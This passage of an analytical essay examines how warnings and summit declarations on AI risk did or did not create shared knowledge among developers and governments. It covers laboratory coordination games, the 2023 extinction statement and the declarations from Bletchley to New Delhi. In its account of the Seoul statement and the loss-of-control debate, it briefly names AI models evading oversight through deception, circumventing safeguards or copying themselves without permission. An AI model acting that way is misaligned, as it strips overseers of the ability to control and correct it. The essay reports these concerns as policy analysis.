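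Other researchers have found the same weakness. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), Dannenberg and colleagues reported that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely the different thresholds were. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell tested whether groups cooperated more if they learned more about the threshold partway through the game. They had 240 people play a ten-round version in groups of six, with $40 each and a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range improved cooperation, and it did not do so reliably.

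These results are discouraging for warnings that a threshold exists somewhere ahead, because nobody can place the point at which AI becomes dangerous within anything like 10 per cent. However, Hurlstone and colleagues note earlier evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. The 2012 results may also understate how much the size of the loss matters, because Barrett and Dannenberg varied it around the same average. By their formula, a loss of €95 would make full cooperation stable even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A document that convinced developers to expect a much larger loss could make up for some vagueness about where the danger begins, though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this.

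### What public pledges change

Students kept their pledges when they had nothing to gain by breaking them. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, groups proposed an average target of 166 chips, but their members together pledged about 158 and bought 77. In the follow-up questionnaire, these students indicated that they had chosen their proposals partly to get others to contribute.

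Peer pressure might close that gap. The Paris climate agreement relies on something like it, as countries announce their own targets and then have their progress reviewed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested the idea on 195 students in groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. If a group gave up 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of losing the money fell steadily, reaching zero at 100 chips. A student who gave up a €1 chip got only €0.45 of benefit from doing so, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma by design.

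In three of the four versions, students graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6, and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the version, the grading came after the pledges, between two rounds of contributions, or at the end. It did not affect earnings.

Review raised groups' targets and students' pledges, but had much less effect on contributions. Grading after the pledges or midway did not significantly change what students gave. Students who knew that grades would come at the end gave 19 per cent more than those in groups without review, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The average chance of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent, a worthwhile reduction that still left most of the danger in place.

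All the groups that gave a lot had pledged a lot, but many that pledged a lot gave little, so only a low pledge was a fairly good guide to what a group would give. The students appear to have realised this. When they could see contributions as well as pledges, they stopped rewarding high pledges, and at the end they marked down people who had pledged more than they gave.

Talk can have more effect on people who already want to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that messages about mood and prospects improved results in another collective-risk game, mainly because cooperative players persisted when the group fell behind. The messages had no effect on genuine free riders.

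### A race in the laboratory

The climate games have no winner, whereas AI developers compete for a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a prize for finishing first. They paired 340 people online, and each person played a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, a player chose Safe, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

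The leader at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Both players read the same instructions and saw each other's moves, so the risk was very nearly common knowledge.

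Players still chose Unsafe in more than half of rounds. They chose it 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. A taste for gambling, which they measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

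The prize helps explain this. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the race lasts nine rounds. Two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other never does, the first wins outright and expects about 99 units, allowing for a 10 per cent chance of a setback. If both choose Unsafe in every round, each faces the full 90 per cent risk and expects about 7 units.

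A rival's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen it. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that players who are behind take more risks. That effect appeared in only some of the statistical models, depended on what both players had just done, and was barely significant at best. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns in exploratory analyses and caution against interpreting them as causal.

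The race also lacks shared loss, the feature that matters most in warnings of catastrophe. A setback harms only the player who suffers it, so players need fear a rival's recklessness only because it might help the rival win. An experiment closer to AI development would combine the race's prize with a loss that falls on both players.

### From players to companies

The reasoning about thresholds should apply fairly well to AI developers, because it depends on payoffs and not on who is playing. A company with analysts may follow it more closely than a student would. Barrett and Dannenberg's formula does not include the number of players, so having only a few developers would not by itself make up for an uncertain threshold. Repeated dealings, which these single-round games leave out, might help.

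Generosity is less likely to carry over from students to executives, who answer to shareholders. The students bought 77 chips when buying none was in their self-interest. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, had people play a collective-risk game through representatives whom they could re-elect or vote out. As the title indicates, voters favoured representatives who pushed others into cooperating over those who simply gave more.

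The loudspeaker's advantage is also harder to transfer, because company heads are rivals and can telephone one another, unlike the butcher and the baker.

Developers start from unequal positions, unlike the players in most of these games. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three of six players contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three gave nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, those who had kept their money continued to give much less. When players could make non-binding pledges, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, and far more groups avoided the loss. The players knew the threshold for avoiding the loss, so the result supports pledges by leading developers only if they can agree on what has to be done.

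In all the danger games, the experimenters also guaranteed that the danger was real and revealed what each player had done, whereas AI developers dispute the danger and can conceal their work. Even if a warning fully succeeded, developers would be in roughly the same position as Milinski's players at the start of the game, knowing the risk and knowing that the others knew it. About half of those groups failed at the highest risk.

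## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Players in the laboratory games had all read the same instructions describing the danger. People in the AI industry had no such shared source in early 2023, and many who feared the technology admitted it only in private. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks called the *Statement on AI Risk* a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. Hendrycks said that even people in the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". If he was right, many of them made the same mistake as the two developers who each thought the other was unworried.

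### The wording

The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability or date and did not explain how extinction might happen, so someone who feared terrorists with AI-designed viruses could sign beside someone who feared loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Mitigation could mean anything from more testing to a worldwide ban, and the signatories did not name any company or government responsible for it.

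"Extinction" was the only word in the statement that left little room for interpretation, so an executive who signed could not easily say later that he had been thinking of job losses or biased software.

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, objected in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”...* that the statement's wording was bound to create alarm, so it should probably be more specific.

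The organisers deliberately kept the statement to one sentence. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested this to draw a broader consensus than a long letter would. Hendrycks told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories limited the statement to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

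The statement's brevity brought in people who would not have signed the same list of demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had declined to sign a longer letter in March, but he signed the Center for AI Safety's sentence. So did the heads of companies that were trying to build such systems. But a signature on so short a text reveals little. Signatures on a list of interventions would have been more informative, though there would have been fewer of them.

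### Who signed and who did not

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton had left Google that month so he could speak more freely. The sentence then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it. Starting with Hinton probably helped, because later signatories didn't have to fear being the only prominent name.

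More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication, and TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks* reported more than 500 signatories that September. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Microsoft's chief technology officer and the heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI.

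The Center for AI Safety's list also includes Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. The prominent Chinese signatories were mostly academics, and none ran a Chinese frontier developer. Their signatures showed that people outside the West shared the worry, but an American company learned little from them about what its Chinese competitors believed.

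Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, did not sign, and neither did Meta's other leaders. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, so the three winners were publicly split. LeCun has argued that even superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Ten weeks earlier, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter with a specific request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Governments were to impose the pause if the laboratories did not arrange one quickly. During it, the laboratories and independent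 experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would check that developers followed them.

Much of this matches the theory's recommendations. The signatories specified when to stop and for how long, and they did not ask any company to stop alone. They also set GPT-4 as the threshold, but gave no way to measure whether a new system had crossed it.

The pause letter's weakness was that its signatories were mostly asking other people to stop. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of Stability AI, and the total later passed 31,000. But Roose noted that few came from the leading AI laboratories. A developer reading the list could learn that many people wanted a pause, but could learn very little about whether its rivals would join one.

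No pause followed. Popular Science observed at the end of May that nobody had yet put the moratorium into effect, and developers went on to train far more powerful systems. According to TIME, when reports emerged that spring that Musk would found a new AI organisation, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter warned that it would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Musk soon founded xAI, and two of its co-founders are on the centre's list of signatories.

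### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Scientists had once paused research for about as long as the Future of Life Institute wanted. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to join them in putting off two types of gene-splicing experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and Berg and his colleagues feared that new genes could spread from it with unpredictable effects.

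The 11 signatories admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists would have to delay or even abandon some worthwhile experiments. They were giving up some of their own work. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* the year before. Berg had already put off further research with his own spliced molecules after a colleague warned of the danger.

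Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine they all observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where most participants agreed that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, scientists had not policed themselves this way since 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

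Berg and his colleagues differed from the AI signatories in ways that the theory predicts would matter. They said what they themselves would do, so anyone who joined them knew that others had already stopped. They described the forbidden experiments precisely enough for any biologist to recognise one. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year, which gave the pause a likely end.

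The biologists had an easier task, too. They could give up two types of experiment and turn to others, whereas a frontier AI developer would be giving up its main business. Most of their field also depended on one funder, the US National Institutes of Health, which could later withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines, while AI developers have no common funder.

Sceptics of AI warnings can also cite the episode, because within a few years experience showed that the dangers of gene-splicing were minimal. Berg thought the early caution may still have helped the technology succeed.

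### How governments responded

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, welcomed the mention of existential threats.

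British policy did not change at once. On 31 May, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as "keenly light touch". When Sunak appeared beside Hassabis at a London technology conference in June, someone asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported that he began with jobs and misuse, then mentioned "very significant risks that some would call existential".

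By October he was quoting the sentence in full. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have "a responsibility to take them seriously". But he told the public not to lose sleep over extinction and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said he would propose an international panel of experts at the Bletchley summit.

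In the United States, the White House's tone had changed by the end of May. When a reporter asked about AI doom after the March letter, the press secretary and several others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent. Two months later, a reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the new statement seriously, and the council's spokesman, John Kirby, replied that "we're taking this extremely seriously" (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). The next day, President Biden told graduating air force cadets that some leading scientists were "very worried" that AI could overtake human thinking and planning (Musto, *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking and planning*, 2023).

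This contrast fits the organisers' hope that the statement would make extreme risks easier to discuss, but it is weak evidence that the statement did so. The contrast is between two different White House officials, who were answering differently worded questions. Kirby said the administration had taken AI seriously since coming into office, and Biden was recalling a meeting with eight scientists. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023), the president also mentioned gathering the heads of AI companies in May. Roose places Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at a meeting with Biden and Vice President Harris that month. American officials were hearing about these dangers from several sources at once.

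The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when the statement appeared, and legislators kept their focus on the risks they had started with. Brando Benifei, who was steering the law through the European Parliament, told Vanham (2023) that existential risks should be neither underestimated nor "over-debated", and that the law concentrated on everyday life. In September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement to the Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She called for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate science for governments, to assess AI's risks and benefits.

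Sunak and von der Leyen used the statement to argue for more study and oversight, and neither asked developers to slow down. Because the signatories had not specified a remedy, politicians could quote them in support of whatever policy they preferred.

### Publicity and regulatory capture

Critics suspected the company heads of advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful. In *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, Thorburn and colleagues (2023) write that talk of existential risk helps companies attract investors, recruit staff by making the work sound important, and shape regulation in their favour. They add that well-meaning academics who join in can end up promoting corporate interests. They also cite an article in which Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research group, accuses big technology companies of lying about the danger.

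The charge about regulation is one of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Critics could point to Altman's support for a government licence for makers of the most advanced models, which a large company could obtain more easily than a small one. He had also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the proposed AI Act, as DW noted, before partly backing down.

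These suspicions matter for common knowledge even if they are only partly true. In the earlier example, a rival's signature was informative because only half of the unworried developers would have signed. If nine in ten of them would sign for the publicity, a signature raises the chance that a rival is worried from 20 per cent to only about 22 per cent, which is too little to change anyone's behaviour.

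Meta would have gained from the publicity too, so its absence suggests that publicity was not enough to make every company sign. This does not prove that the others were sincere, because Meta's leaders had a commercial reason to stay away as well as LeCun's scientific one. Meta was releasing models for anyone to download, and rules based on fear of extinction might have restricted that. The objection does not apply to signatories with little to sell, such as the university professors and Hinton, who had given up his job at Google.

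### Distraction from present harms

The other main complaint was that the statement drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues argued this in the magazine *Noema*. Three of the four worked at Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio belongs to, and the fourth was a vice president at Google Research, so there was disagreement within institutions as well as between them.

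They thought extinction by a superintelligent AI was possible but very unlikely, and they expected warning signs. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Before an AI could operate without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to intervene. They compared the danger to an asteroid strike, a known extinction risk on which the world spends relatively little because it is improbable.

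Richards and colleagues argued that not every AI risk can be a priority, because governments pass a limited number of laws each year and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. On their account, a prominent public statement lets everyone see that others are focused on the same issue, which makes it useful but can also make it harmful. Remedies for different risks can also conflict. A ban on releasing models openly might keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. Richards and colleagues supported some research on extreme risks and objected only to ranking extinction by AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

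That October, the US government advisory committee NAIAC similarly warned in *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) that arguments about existential risk should not detract from dealing with existing risks or crowd out the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks answered that nothing prevented regulators from managing AI's "urgent, ongoing harms" as well as the risk of extinction. He told reporters this and compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s who urged caution before anyone had built a bomb. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he pointed out that pandemics were not on the public's mind before COVID-19. His argument that regulators can do both is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns exclude each other, but it does not answer the point about limited attention. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether warnings of extinction crowd out other worries.

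Richards and colleagues also asked why researchers who find extinction plausible do not stop all AI research. They suspected that most researchers, deep down, consider extinction a distant prospect. That may be true of many, but the fact that company heads keep developing AI does not show that they believe the same. A developer that puts the danger at one in four will still race if it expects its rivals to.

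### What the signatures made common knowledge

After 30 May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each knew that the other two had publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction, and each knew that the others knew it. The organisers had verified the names, and newspapers and broadcasters had spread them around the world. This may have changed little for the three, who had met Sunak together the week before, when existential threats came up. Their employees, academics, officials and rival companies had not been at that meeting and probably learned more. The list also made it obvious that Meta's leaders had not signed, which was discouraging because in a race one developer can undo the restraint of all the others.

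The list of signatories did not show how likely they thought extinction was. A rival developer that believed every signature was sincere still could not tell whether it was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because that depends on how large each developer thinks the danger is.

The signatories also did not say what they would do if the others slowed down. OpenAI had come closest to an answer elsewhere. In the week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues called for cooperation among the leading developers and for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In an earlier text, which the Future of Life Institute quoted in its March letter, OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. OpenAI did not say how to recognise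 that point. The signatories of the March letter replied that the point was "now", but the companies continued training models.

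## The Bletchley Declaration and the summit texts that followed

Five months after the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Unlike a chief executive, who can speak for only one company, a government can pass laws that bind every developer in its territory, including those whose heads refused to sign any statement.

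Most of the Bletchley Declaration is about subjects other than the most capable AI models. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", then covers fairness, privacy and bias, and first discusses the most capable models in the fourth paragraph.

### What the governments recognised

The Bletchley Declaration's central claim is that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". By accepting the word "potential", governments agreed that a catastrophe was possible without saying how likely it was. They also left "catastrophic" undefined, so it could mean anything from a long blackout to human extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the text stops short of AI takeover or extinction and graded the wording "maybe B+", but was more impressed by the number and importance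 of the countries that signed.

The governments named two sources of danger, misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The phrase covers both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that resists attempts to switch it off, though only the second comes close to loss of control. A government that worried only about unreliable chatbots could therefore honestly endorse the wording.

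Even so, this was probably the boldest phrase in the declaration. Governments have long dealt with misuse by finding and punishing the people responsible. By listing control separately from misuse, they accepted that a model could do great harm that nobody intended. They also admitted that the capabilities behind these risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A government that has endorsed those words cannot easily claim that its own companies' next model is certain to be safe.

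In the Bletchley Declaration, governments affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing" a broad list of issues, including safety, human oversight, privacy and bias. For the risks from frontier models, they put more stress on learning about remedies than on applying them. They described "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" as "especially urgent".

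### What they undertook to do

In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments used "affirm", "recognise" and "note" for what they believed, and "resolve" for what they promised. They resolved to work together on safe AI, cooperate on the risks of frontier models, support a network of scientific research, and keep up a global dialogue. None of these promises obliged a government to regulate a company or delay a model. The only future step they gave a date for was their next meeting, which they looked forward to holding in 2024.

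The promise to cooperate on frontier risks comes closest to action. The governments resolved "to identify, understand and as appropriate act", which committed them to study the danger but to act on it only if they later saw fit. They also planned "respective risk-based policies", which each country would write for itself and which might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A government that did nothing could say that its circumstances were different, so it is hard to see what would count as breaking the promise. That limits how far it can reassure rivals, who would need to be able to tell if another government had broken it.

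The governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. But they only encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

The promise of a shared scientific understanding was more definite, and it led to the International AI Safety Report. It was also the part of the declaration closest to a plan for common knowledge, because rival governments that rely on the same evidence can each know what the others have read. The promise covered only "risks of shared concern". The governments wanted to sustain the understanding "as capabilities continue to increase", which assumed that AI would keep getting more powerful while they studied it.

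The vagueness of these texts is defensible. Governments had just admitted that they did not fully understand the models, so they could not yet say which ones to forbid. In the laboratory games, groups that did not know where the danger began nearly always failed to avoid it. Studying the problem first therefore made sense, provided it narrowed the uncertainty in time.

### How the United States and China came to endorse one text

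Sunak invited China despite objections from within his party. In his October speech, he had argued there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who appeared on stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

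Each government could find wording it liked in the declaration. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries and likes to discuss AI at the United Nations, so it could welcome the references to "existing international fora" and to bridging the digital divide. American and British ministers did not want to burden their own companies, and could point to the phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate". The clause about national circumstances protected all the signatories by allowing their approaches to differ.

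Before the summit, an American official might have supposed that Beijing saw talk of catastrophic AI as a Western device for holding China back, and a Chinese official might have supposed that Washington was using the danger as an excuse for chip controls. Afterwards, each knew that the other's government would publicly acknowledge the risk of catastrophic harm and problems of control in the same text as its main rival. This modestly corrected what each believed about the other's views, though it showed more about what the other government was willing to say than about what it feared.

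A sceptic can explain the endorsements as diplomatic courtesy. Countries gave up nothing by endorsing the declaration, and refusing would have embarrassed the host and made them look reckless. The UK government's copy has no signatures and lists the countries under the words "The countries represented were". Every country that came agreed, so nobody could tell which of them would have accepted almost any text. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing new models before release.

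The UK government (2023) called the declaration a "world-first agreement". This seems fair if it means that the United States and China had not jointly acknowledged catastrophic risks from advanced AI before. Officials usually check such texts closely, because other governments can quote them years later. In October 2023, China had also called for AI to remain under human control in a governance initiative, and Xi Jinping was still urging this on President Trump in 2026, which suggests that China's support was more than diplomatic courtesy.

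But China also gave up little by repeating its warnings. A country that is behind in a race gains if the leader slows down, so an American official could hear the same Chinese warnings for three years and still doubt the motive. The declaration was a first as a public record, but it was weak evidence of what either government would do.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

The next summit, the AI Seoul Summit, produced the most precise description of the danger in the series. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued by ministers from 27 countries and the European Union, refers to "severe risks" instead of catastrophe, but gives examples. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception,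 or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers were concerned about a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, meaning both what it can do and what it tends to do.

They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without proper safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the following summit, in France. The plan was heavily hedged, but with agreed thresholds every developer and government could have known when extra caution was due. Reaching a threshold would have called for safeguards, but not necessarily a halt.

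China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but were not on the Seoul list. Mexico and New Zealand were new. So China, the United States' main rival, did not endorse the summits' clearest account of loss of control. Leaders of a smaller group of countries issued a separate declaration at Seoul. According to the UK government, they recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and noted the safety commitments that companies had made.

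The thresholds do not appear in the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. IISD's *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission endorsed the statement, which supports AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, trustworthy, and sustainable". The participants praised the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but wrote nothing about catastrophe or loss of control.

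China endorsed the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain declined. Officials in Brussels had circulated a version three days before the summit, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), so the two countries were not reacting to a last-minute surprise. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain's reasons were different. Its government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so its objection was partly that the statement did too little.

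A year later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed an even milder text. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm", and it contains "voluntary" ten times. The participants concentrated on access to AI, economic growth, skills and energy. On security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. They agreed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", whereas governments at Bletchley had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks.

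They had mostly settled this wording beforehand. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final text apart from small corrections and blanks for the names and number of countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration was expected on Friday but came out late on Saturday. The delay clearly led to no major rewriting.

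Counts of the endorsements differ because countries kept joining. India's IT minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total, including the two organisations, to 91, all of which The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted as nations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the European Union. The ministry's list now has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

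| Text | Catastrophe | Loss of control | Duties on developers | Who endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Issues of control", with no examples | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety; encouragement to be open about plans | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
| Seoul ministerial, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Evading oversight, deception, unapproved self-copying | "Particular responsibility"; plan to identify risk thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China |
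| Paris, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | No new duties | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | "Industry-led voluntary measures" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China and Britain |

Across the four texts, fewer governments endorsed the ones that described danger more definitely. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the New Delhi text, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to one with demanding commitments. The pattern does not prove that stronger wording drove countries away, because later hosts also invited more countries.

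### After New Delhi

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's August announcement, the Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), mentions "potential initiatives and outcomes" but no declaration. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, had earlier said that the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, and that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported. Participants at the Paris summit had promised to help start it.

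The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. This is only a new name for the technology, though it sounds more alarming than anything in the Bletchley text.

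During the same visit, Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). About a week later, Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two leaders took much the same positions in November at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

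The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two leaders had nonetheless agreed on one limit. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described it as keeping humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would let an AI system make many smaller decisions by itself. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The limit also applies only to how armed forces use AI, not to how companies develop it. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

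Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

### Whether the shared recognition still stands

No government has withdrawn its endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand added its own in October 2024, almost a year after the summit. Of the original 28 countries, all but Nigeria and Türkiye later endorsed the New Delhi text, which contradicts nothing they had agreed before. On this view, the recognition of danger still stands, because the governments still know that they all acknowledged it in front of each other in 2023 and do not need to repeat it at every meeting.

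The choice of hosts also helps explain the softer wording. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* suggests that each summit reflected its host's character, with Bletchley focusing on existential risk and New Delhi on development and inclusion. If so, the fact that the Indian text doesn't mention catastrophe is weak evidence that anyone stopped believing in it. A government can care about loss of control and still sign a document about affordable access to computing power. The incident channel also fits this reading, since two governments would have little need for one if they thought AI was harmless.

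But the shared record from 2023 shows what governments were willing to say at the time. The UK government's website now labels its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) as published under the "Sunak Conservative government", which lost power in 2024. The American administration that endorsed the declaration left office in January 2025. A Chinese official who wants to know what Washington believes today will give more weight to what Trump said in Shenzhen than to what Raimondo agreed to at Bletchley.

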